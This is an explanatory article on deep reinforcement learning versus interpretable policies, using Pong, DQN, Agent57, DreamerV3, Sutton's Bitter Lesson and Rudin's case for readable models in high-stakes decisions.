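# Interpretable alternatives to deep reinforcement learning: prospects and limits

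## Deep Q-learning and interpretable policies: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a large function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), to turn the agent's observations into actions. Since 2013 it has produced strong players of video games and board games, and controllers for simulated robots. But people can't read the resulting decision rules, because they consist of hundreds of thousands of weights, none of which means much on its own.

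Some researchers want to replace these networks with something a person can follow, such as a small decision tree, a list of rules, a formula or a short program. Judging this proposal requires a rough idea of how the networks learn and what the replacements look like, and the video game Pong is enough to illustrate both.

### Pong as a learning problem

In the Atari version of Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left-hand one. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation lists six actions, but some duplicate others, so the agent effectively has three: up, down and stay. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. The game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

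The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act. A single screen doesn't fully capture it, because a still picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so researchers usually supply the last few screens together. The *reward* is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 on every other step, which is nearly all of them. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. It can be a short instruction, such as "always move towards the ball", or a network with a million weights.

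The agent's aim is a high *return*, the total reward over an episode (here, one game). Many algorithms count later reward for less, by multiplying it by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now counts for about 0.61 of a point. With no discount, the return of a game of Pong is the final margin, between −21 and +21.

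The problem is hard because rewards are delayed. Points are usually won by a well-placed hit, but the reward arrives dozens of steps later, after many paddle movements that made no difference. The algorithm has to work out which of these actions led to the point.

### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, handles the delay by keeping an estimate for every pair of state and action. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. Given correct Q-values the policy is trivial: take the action with the highest one. The algorithm starts with arbitrary values and corrects them after each step the agent takes:

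$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which scales each correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old value and a newer estimate of the same quantity. The newer estimate is slightly better informed because it comes a step later and includes a reward the agent has received.

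Suppose the ball is coming towards the agent's paddle, a little above it, and the agent moves up. The table holds 0.40 for this state and action. Nobody scores on this step, so $r = 0$. The paddle is now better placed, and the best Q-value in the new state is 0.60. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the better-informed estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594. This is 0.194 above the old value, so the new value is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.194 = 0.4194. The value of moving up has risen, even though the step brought no reward, because it led to a better position. Over many games, such updates carry credit backwards from the moment the ball passes the opponent, through the moments just before it, to the hit that won the point.

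An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never discover a better one. The usual remedy is for the agent to act at random with a probability ε that shrinks during learning. These random actions don't distort the estimates, because the update uses the value of the highest-valued next action, whichever action the agent takes next. Q-learning can therefore also learn from steps taken by an older or less skilled version of the agent.

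### From a table to a network

A table of Q-values works for small problems but not for screen images. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 possible colours, which allows about $10^{70{,}800}$ different screens. Pong shows very few of these, but its ball and two paddles still have hundreds of millions of possible arrangements. A table also treats each arrangement as a separate case, so an agent that has learned to move up when the ball is at height 80 must learn separately what to do at height 81. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the approach "totally impractical" for this reason.

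Their deep Q-network, or DQN, computes the Q-values instead of looking them up. Its input is the last four screens, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns, feed a layer of 256 units, and the output layer gives a Q-value for each action. With Pong's six actions, the network has about 680,000 weights. It uses the same weights for every screen, so a correction for a ball at height 80 also shifts the values at height 81, usually in the right direction.

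Training pulls the network's output towards the same kind of target as in the table. Write θ for the weights and $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for the output. For each step in a batch of experience the algorithm computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

(or just $y = r$ if the game ended there) and adjusts θ to reduce the loss, the average squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big]$$

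In the example, the target is 0.594, the output is 0.40 and the squared error is about 0.038. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts all the weights to bring the output closer to 0.594.

Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, its values growing instead of settling, and most of the field had gone back to simpler linear functions. DQN counters this in two ways. The first is a *replay memory*, which stores the agent's steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. The network trains on random batches of 32 steps from this memory, which in the 2013 experiments held the most recent million frames. Consecutive screens of Pong are almost identical, and the agent's current policy affects which screens it sees, so without the memory a network that favours moving up would soon be training mostly on positions near the top of the screen. Random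 batches mix old behaviour with new, and each step can be used in many updates. According to *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research post on the 2015 version of DQN, disabling the memory "caused a severe deterioration in performance."

The other device is the *target network*, whose weights are the $\theta^-$ in the formula. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the same weights it was adjusting, so every update also moved the targets. In the 2015 version, DeepMind added a second copy of the network to compute the targets. Its weights stay fixed for many updates and then take on the current values of $\theta$, so the network being trained has a stationary target to fit between refreshes.

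PPO, the other deep method common in this field, trains a network to output action probabilities directly. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) keeps each change small by removing the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

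### Policies that people can read

A decision tree over raw pixels would be no easier to follow than a network, because a test such as "is pixel 4,071 brighter than 0.3?" has no clear meaning in Pong. Most interpretable policies for Atari games therefore start from *object-level input*, a list of objects with their positions and velocities. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that extracts such lists, either from the colours on the screen or, much faster, from the 128 bytes of the game's memory. In Pong, the moving objects are the ball and the two paddles. Their horizontal and vertical positions in the last two frames come to 12 numbers, compared with 28,224 in DQN's input, and the change between frames gives their velocities. A policy can respond only to what the list includes. Delfosse and colleagues treat walls as background and leave them out, which does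 no harm in Pong but means that an agent in Ms. Pac-Man has no information about the maze.

With objects as input, a policy for Pong can be very short. Let `gap` be the height of the ball minus the height of the agent's paddle, in pixels. A *decision tree* asks one question at a time, and the reader follows the answers down to an action:

```
gap > 4 ?
  yes: UP
  no:  gap < -4 ?
         yes: DOWN
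         no:  STAY
```

In a *rule list* the order matters, and the first rule whose condition holds decides the action:

```
1. if the ball is moving away:  STAY
2. if gap > 4:                  UP
3. if gap < -4:                 DOWN
4. otherwise:                   STAY
```

A *formula* turns the inputs into a number and the number into an action. This one aims at the height the ball will have eight steps later:

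```
u = gap + 8 * (change in the ball's height since the last step)
UP if u > 4, DOWN if u < -4, otherwise STAY
```

A *program* can have loops and intermediate results as well, so it can trace the ball's path through a bounce:

```
def act(ball, previous, paddle):
    dx = ball.x - previous.x
    dy = ball.y - previous.y
    if dx <= 0:                        # ball moving away
        return "STAY"
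    x, y = ball.x, ball.y
    while x < paddle.x:                # follow it to the paddle
        x, y = x + dx, y + dy
        if y < FLOOR or y > CEILING:   # bounce off a wall
            dy = -dy
    if y > paddle.y + 4: return "UP"
    if y < paddle.y - 4: return "DOWN"
    return "STAY"
```

Policies produced by a learning algorithm are less tidy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) shows four of them for Pong side by side. The paper's own policy is a tree in the form of a Python program, with half a dozen if-else tests and a score of 15.5. The second consists of nine weighted logic rules, one of which gives a weight of 0.38 to moving up when the ball is above the paddle and travelling right. The third is a set of rules so long that it takes up two panels of the paper's questionnaire. The fourth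 is a formula that squares or cubes weighted sums of up to 24 positions, then adds the results using further weights. Few people could work out from the formula what it does with a given ball.

So the form of a policy doesn't settle whether anyone can read it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a very deep tree may be too much for a person to work through, while a network with only a few hidden units may not be. Trees that people regard as readable can be quite small. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tree that balances a pole on a cart has four paths, and a reader can check every one. For the harder task of swinging the pole up first, the tree has 29 nodes, and the paper concedes that this may already be too many to take in whole, though a reader can still check its parts. (What it takes to "understand"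 a policy is itself in dispute.)

The policies discussed so far are interpretable in themselves. Other work keeps the network as the policy and explains its decisions afterwards. The survey reserves *interpretability* for a property of the model and uses *explainability* for the extra step of explaining an opaque one. A common after-the-fact explanation is an importance map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affected a decision. Kohler and colleagues object that such a map shows which inputs mattered but not how the policy used them. Suppose the map for a Pong network highlights the opponent's paddle. The network might be using the opponent's position to predict the next shot, or as a stand-in for the ball, or in some way that nobody has thought of. Kohler and colleagues' program also uses the opponent's position, but a reader can see how. In one branch, for a ball in the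 far part of the screen, the opponent's height alone determines whether the paddle goes up or down.

A tree trained to imitate a network can serve as an interpretable policy or as an explanation of the network. It is a policy if it plays the game, and you can then read it to see what the agent will do. If the network keeps playing, the tree is only an explanation, and it is wrong wherever its choice of action differs from the network's.

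### Counting cost and score

Researchers usually measure how much experience an agent needs in *environment steps*, where one step is one action taken in the environment. Atari papers often count frames instead, and the two are easy to confuse. In the current standard version of Pong, each action lasts for four frames, so the frame count is four times the step count. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) follows the common practice of training for 200 million frames per game. That is 50 million steps at four frames per step, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

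Raw scores mean different things in different games, so papers convert them to a *human-normalized score*:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Human-normalized scores set random play to 0 and a human reference player to 1 (many papers write this as 100 percent). For Pong, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists −20.7 for random play, 14.6 for the human and 19.5 for DQN, which gives DQN a normalized score of 40.2 / 35.3, or about 1.14. A perfect 21–0 record would give only 1.18, so there is almost no room to improve on DQN in Pong. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalizes its results with the same random and human scores.

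Small differences on this scale mean little, because a score can depend on how the games start. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scores 1.32 in Pong when each game starts with a few idle moves, and 1.02 when it starts from positions reached in human play. A score above 1 also does not mean that the agent plays better than the best people, because the reference player was a professional games tester, not a champion. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calculates that the median human world record, across the 58 Atari games that have one, is about 44 on the same scale.

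## The case for deep reinforcement learning

Supporters of deep reinforcement learning point to its record, which starts with DQN. Training networks by trial and error has worked for Pong, Go, Minecraft and language models, often with few changes to the method, and no policy that people can read has covered a comparable range. On this view, the results justify accepting unreadable policies, and research on small trees and programs is work on methods that deep reinforcement learning has already surpassed.

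### What DQN achieved in 2015

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested a single design on 49 Atari games. The network was somewhat larger than the 2013 version, with three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units. They trained a new copy on each game for about 38 days' worth of play, using the same layers, learning algorithm and settings every time. They had chosen the settings through an informal search on five of the games, including Pong.

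The agent received the screen, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions, but no information about what each action did. Scores differ greatly in scale between games, so during training Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but it meant the agent could not distinguish small rewards from large ones.

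For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes, without sound. DQN played 30 episodes of each game under the same time limit. It achieved more than 75% of the tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. The study counted 75% as human-level, which is a fairly modest standard. DQN scored far above it in some games, above all Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and the network learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball got behind the wall and cleared bricks from above.

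The comparison with earlier learning algorithms bears more directly on the dispute over readable policies. The best of these used linear functions, which multiply each feature of the screen by a weight and add up the results, and people had designed the features with Atari games in mind. DQN beat the best earlier result in 43 of the 49 games without any such features. Mnih and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, keeping the replay memory and the target network, and performance fell on the five games they tried. So the depth of the network mattered, at least when the input was raw pixels. (With better features a linear learner could come much closer, as Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, soon found.)

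### Where DQN failed

DQN did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, followed by Private Eye, Gravitar and Frostbite. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring anything. This is hard for Q-learning because, as long as every reward is 0, the target for each action is just the discounted value of the next state, and those values contain no information about the game yet. The agent must first find a reward by acting at random. If this took 20 particular choices in a row, with 18 actions to choose from each time, random play would succeed about once in $10^{25}$ attempts. Real games are easier because many routes lead to the same place, but they can require hundreds of actions before the first positive reward.

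Skiing, which was not one of the 49 games but is in the set of 57 that researchers now use, is hard for a different reason. The player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the whole reward arrives at the end. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004, so the agent has almost no reason to go through the early gates.

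The policies were also narrow. A network that DQN had trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Only the learning procedure carried over between games. Each policy may have relied on shortcuts that would fail if its game changed slightly.

### From DQN to the present

Researchers spent the next five years working on these failures. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead before each move. Its average score was very high, but it still learned nothing useful in a few games. It scored about 275 on the human-normalized scale in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

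Averages hide such failures. DeepMind's post on its next agent, also titled *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), gives an example with 20 tasks. One agent scores 5 on eight tasks, 2 on four and 0 on the other eight, for a mean of 2.4. A second agent scores 1.5 on every task. The first has the higher mean and median, although it fails completely on eight tasks that the second can do.

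The agent itself, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe in full, was the first to beat the human tester in all 57 games. It attacks the problem of rare rewards by paying itself for novelty. At each step it computes an extra reward $r^i_t$, which is high when the current situation differs from those it has met before, both in the present episode and over the whole of training. A single architecture learns 32 policies, and policy $j$ aims to maximize

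$$r_{j,t} = r^e_t + \beta_j\, r^i_t$$

where $r^e_t$ is the reward from the game and $\beta_j$ sets the weight on novelty. A policy with a high $\beta_j$ wanders into new rooms even when nothing there scores points. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 up to 0.9999. At 0.9999, the penalty 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, which makes Skiing learnable. Before each episode a simple selection algorithm picks one of the 32 policies, favouring those that have recently scored well in the game but still trying the others now and then.

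Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reached the same result with 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play. This weakens an obvious objection from supporters of readable policies, that deep reinforcement learning needs too much play. The paper's agent, MEME, makes several changes to Agent57. The most important is that it computes learning targets from the current network instead of a target network, which is an old copy of the weights. Using the old copy keeps learning stable but delays the spread of new information. To keep learning stable, MEME ignores an update if the current estimate has already drifted far from the old copy's estimate and the update would push it further away.

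The figures below come from Kapturowski and colleagues, rescaled so that the human tester scores 1. The last column gives each agent's score at the 5th percentile of games, which is close to its worst score.

| Agent | Training frames per game | Games above human | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 50.0 | 20.4 | 0.00 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 47.7 | 19.3 | 1.16 |
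| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 40.9 | 11.9 | 1.19 |

*Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports a still higher mean, 100.8. Its agent explores by blending the action preferences of several policies and learns which blends work best. With a billion training frames per game, it beat the human world record in 24 games, fewer than half of the total. The world record is a much harder standard than the score of a tester with two hours of practice. The mean is a poor guide to how close the agent came to the record in the other games. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, human world records themselves have a mean of about 993 on this scale, because a few of them are extremely high.

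No single agent scores best in every game. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares several agents after 200 million frames, in games that occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random. In Ice Hockey, DQN loses by 7 goals, the human reference player wins by 1, and DreamerV3, a more recent agent, wins by 57. In Amidar, DreamerV3 scores 3,612 and BTR + RISE scores 14,387, compared with 1,720 for the human and 1,269 for DQN.

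DreamerV3 matters more for the range of tasks it can learn than for its Atari scores. Experts must adjust most deep reinforcement learning algorithms for each new kind of task, which weakens any claim that the algorithms are general. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran DreamerV3 with one fixed configuration on more than 150 tasks, including simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Atari. It did better than PPO in every domain, and on Atari it outscored MuZero at 200 million frames with a fraction of the computation.

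The agent consists of three networks. A *world model* compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. A second network estimates returns, and a third chooses actions. The last two train on 16-step sequences that the world model generates, so the agent gets a lot of practice from each real step.

Hafner and colleagues then tried the same configuration on Minecraft, where the agent has to work through a chain of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, in a world that is new in every episode. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier system needed recordings of human play and 720 processors for the same length of time. Hafner and colleagues did make the task easier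 in one way. A policy that picks its actions partly at random has difficulty holding a key down for a long time, so they let the agent break blocks without doing so.

In the latest step in this line, people no longer write the learning rule either. Q-learning's update is a formula that a person worked out. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) replaced such formulas with a neural network that determines how an agent should change its policy and predictions after each experience. The network starts out random. Hundreds of agents learn with it in parallel, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the network in the direction that would have made the agents learn better. Oh and colleagues first trained a rule on the 57 Atari games, then tested it on two other collections of tasks that it had not been trained on.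 Adding those tasks to the training set gave a stronger rule, which they tested on further unseen games such as Sokoban and NetHack. On several benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed algorithms.

The rule that trains the policy is now as hard to interpret as the policy itself, which makes these agents harder to understand. Supporters of deep reinforcement learning can accept this and still count the result in their favour, as another case of a learned component replacing a hand-designed one.

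### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general form of this argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, as listed in *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's page of notes on the essay. In each field, researchers tried to build in what people knew about the problem, but methods that relied on raw computation eventually did better.

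Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it often works for the length of a project. The assumption fails over longer periods. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten. This increase benefits methods that can turn computation into better play, but not a handwritten rule for Pong.

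Some deep reinforcement learning methods improve with scale. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million weights, on two tasks. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience. More updates per step of experience also helped. A research group with a bigger budget can therefore buy better performance fairly predictably. Nobody has shown a comparable curve for decision trees with a few dozen nodes, which have to stay small to remain readable.

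MEME fits Sutton's lesson less neatly, because it needed 200 times less experience than Agent57 as a result of people thinking about why learning was slow. A defender of Sutton can reply that these ideas concern learning in general and include nothing about objects in the games, such as ladders or keys. By contrast, Go-Explore, which also did well on the hardest exploration games, relied on a way of shrinking the screen that Kapturowski and colleagues describe as highly specific to Atari. On this reading, Sutton warns against building in knowledge about the *task* but leaves plenty of room for knowledge about how to learn.

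Sutton's argument counts heavily against writing the rules of good play by hand, but it applies less directly to readable policies that a machine finds by search. Search is a general method that benefits from cheaper computation. The chess programs that overtook human champions in the 1990s won mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, without deep networks, and a computer can also search through candidate programs or trees. The argument counts against the policies found this way only if requiring them to be readable stops the search from making use of more computation. That is probably true for very small trees, but it is much less clear for programs, which can grow by adding functions that a reader can check one at a time.

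### Nobody has to name the features

Another argument for deep reinforcement learning is that a network can learn its own features. The trees and formulas for Pong in the previous section all took the positions of the ball and paddles as given. Somebody had to decide that these positions mattered and write software to find them on the screen. According to Mnih and colleagues, reinforcement learning before DQN worked mainly where people could design useful features by hand or where the full state consisted of a few numbers. Their network took in pixels, and training shaped its features to help it predict reward.

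Mnih and colleagues give some evidence that these features were sensible. In one sequence from Pong, as the ball approached the agent's paddle, the network valued every action at about 0.7. A moment later the value of moving up was still high, but the value of moving down had dropped to −0.9 because the paddle would have missed the ball. The network was never given the ball's position, yet its values depended on it in the right way. For Space Invaders, they mapped the activity in the network's last hidden layer and found that some screens that looked quite different lay close together. Some of these differed in the orange bunkers that protect the player, which matter little near the end of a level. A person listing objects for a decision tree would probably have included the bunkers, and the tree would have had to learn when to ignore them.

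Supporters also apply the argument outside games. Whoever writes the list of features limits what the policy can respond to, as with the missing maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man. A careful programmer can fix such an omission in an Atari game. With a camera on a moving robot, there may be no agreed list of relevant things, and any list will leave out something that turns out to matter. A network trained on the images doesn't need such a list. DreamerV3 goes further by learning its features mostly from reconstructing what the agent observes. Performance fell more when Hafner and colleagues blocked this source of learning than when they blocked the signals from reward, so the agent can learn much of what it needs to see before it scores any points.

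This is a strong argument for learned perception, but a weaker one for learned, unreadable *decisions*, because a network could find the objects and pass them to a short program that chooses the action. A supporter of end-to-end training would object that if the network must pass on a list of named objects, the reward can no longer push it towards features that have no name. How much this reduces performance depends on the task, and in Pong the effect must be small.

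### From games to language models

The strongest argument for deep reinforcement learning today is its use in training language models, rather than its results on Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version of the DreamerV3 paper published in *Nature* in 2025, describes reinforcement learning as a key component in improving language models beyond what their pretraining data demonstrate. The earlier version of the paper gives two examples, both from 2022: a method that uses human feedback to train models to follow instructions, and CodeRL, which trains models to write programs.

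The terms from Pong also apply to training a language model. The state is the text so far. An action is the choice of the next token, a word or a piece of one, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward usually comes once the answer is complete. It may be a score that predicts how much people would like the answer, or the result of a check, such as whether a generated program passes its tests. An algorithm such as PPO then makes the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. As in Pong, the algorithm has to spread the credit for one late result over many actions.

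For this task there is no readable policy to compare with. A tree for Pong chooses among three useful actions using about a dozen numbers, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using all the preceding text, which may be a whole book. Programs have held conversations by following written rules since the 1960s, but nobody has written or learned a tree or rule list that can answer open questions or write working software nearly as well as current language models. A proposal to replace deep reinforcement learning everywhere therefore fails for language models, which are now the method's most economically important application.

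The success of language models doesn't rule out narrower proposals for interpretable alternatives. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of existing text, and reinforcement learning builds on the result. Their success shows that large networks can represent language and that trial and error can improve them further. It is little evidence about a controller for a pump or a traffic light, where the inputs are few and already have names, and an engineer may want to check every branch of its logic.

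### Were symbolic methods overtaken?

Symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and programs, had decades of work and much of the field's attention before DQN. Networks then overtook them in one area after another. Supporters of deep reinforcement learning conclude from this history that if readable policies could have matched networks, somebody would have found them by now, and that networks will also outperform the results of any new work on trees and programs.

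The results above test this claim only in part. In 2015, DQN was compared with linear functions of hand-designed features, but not with trees, rule lists or programs. Later Atari studies compared neural agents with each other. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on 18 control tasks whose inputs were short lists of numbers, where a small tree or formula would have its best chance, but the methods it beat were also deep. So these studies don't compare deep networks with readable policies on the tasks that suit readable policies best.

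The history is also less one-sided than it sounds. Around 2012, a similar argument would have led researchers to give up on neural networks for Q-learning, as most of the field already had. Within three years, a replay memory, a target network and faster hardware were enough to overturn that conclusion.

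## The case for replacing opaque policies with interpretable ones

The best-developed argument for readable models comes from outside reinforcement learning. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, works on predictions that affect people's lives, such as whether a borrower will default or a released prisoner will reoffend. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should train models they can read for such predictions, instead of training opaque models and explaining them afterwards.

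### Explanations that don't match the model

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The usual remedy is to explain it with a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that such "explanations must be wrong," because if the simpler model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which one.

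Even close agreement between an opaque model and its imitation doesn't show that they work in the same way. COMPAS is a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in these data. Race could therefore improve a linear model's predictions of the scores even if COMPAS itself doesn't use race.

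Importance maps have a related weakness. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

A black box may not be more accurate than an interpretable model. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data whose inputs already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these helped much more than changing the algorithm.

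Her best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

```
1. if age is 18-20 and sex is male:          ARREST
2. if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:   ARREST
3. if more than 3 prior offences:            ARREST
4. otherwise:                                NO ARREST
```

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimizing

$$\text{fraction of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

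With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list has similar error rates to COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs that people type in by hand. If they get 1% of the inputs wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

COMPAS is weak evidence against deep learning, though. As Rudin notes, experts designed it without any standard learning algorithm, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. A dataset from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, gives a fairer comparison. FICO released it for a 2018 competition to explain black-box predictions of loan default, believing that no readable model would be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test accuracy of 72.2% for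 an eight-layer neural network, 72.3% for boosted trees (a large collection of trees that vote) and 73.8% for a readable model that adds up a few sub-scores. A single tree with seven leaves reaches about 72%. The margins of error are around two points, so the four models effectively tie.

Rudin suggests a possible rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the best interpretable model is. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) exempt from this argument low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and decisions that people can check afterwards. By this standard, a policy that plays Pong doesn't need to be interpretable,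 and Atari games matter only as a place to develop methods.

Rudin also answers several objections. The first is that readable models take more work, because finding the best small model is a hard computational problem and experts have to help choose the inputs. Rudin agrees, but argues that in high-stakes settings avoiding a flawed model is worth the effort. The second is that black boxes find hidden patterns. Rudin replies that a readable model can often use the same pattern if the researcher picks a form flexible enough to express it. The third is that people will game a model they can read. With a well-designed score this may even help, because people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their credit score.

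Rudin's case is harder to make for images, because the inputs are raw pixels. She proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, such as a bird's throat with a sparrow's throat from the training set. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they are built from. But a reader learns only which examples counted and how much, and the network's measure of similarity remains as opaque as before, so this kind of interpretability is much weaker than the rule list's.

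### Interpretable reinforcement learning as a grand challenge

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the last of ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning. Their main example is a system that sets insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. The state includes glucose level, diet and exercise, and the reward is positive when blood sugar stays in a healthy range. They expect a readable policy to be easier to correct, and say that people who understand it could remove harmful actions, which would also leave the algorithm with less to search.

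Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "there are currently no general interpretable well-performing methods for deep reinforcement learning". They ask what constraints would produce a policy that is both readable and good, whether the description of the state can be simplified, and under what assumptions a good readable policy exists at all. On the last question, they discuss an early method that wrote policies as short programs, which scored slightly worse than the networks it started from. The programs may have lost performance because they were imitations, or because no good short program existed. Rudin and colleagues would like a simple test to distinguish these cases before anyone spends months on a search.

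### When a simple accurate model is likely to exist

For prediction, there is at least a theory of when such a search should succeed. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, $\hat L(f)$ the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest loss. For a tolerance $\theta \ge 0$, the *Rashomon set* is

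$$\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta) = \{f\in\mathcal F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

and the *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to it:

$$\hat R_{ratio}(\mathcal F,\theta) = \frac{\mathcal V(\hat R_{set}(\mathcal F,\theta))}{\mathcal V(\mathcal F)}$$

Here $\mathcal V$ measures volume, or simply counts the models if the class is finite.

Suppose a lender has records of ten borrowers, whose debts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% of their income. Each model in the class predicts repayment if the debt is at most a fraction $a$ of income, with $a$ between 0 and 1. If the five least indebted borrowers repaid and the others defaulted, any cut-off between 0.45 and 0.55 gives no errors. A tolerance of θ = 0.1 allows one error in ten, so every cut-off between 0.35 and 0.65 is in the Rashomon set, and the Rashomon ratio is 0.3.

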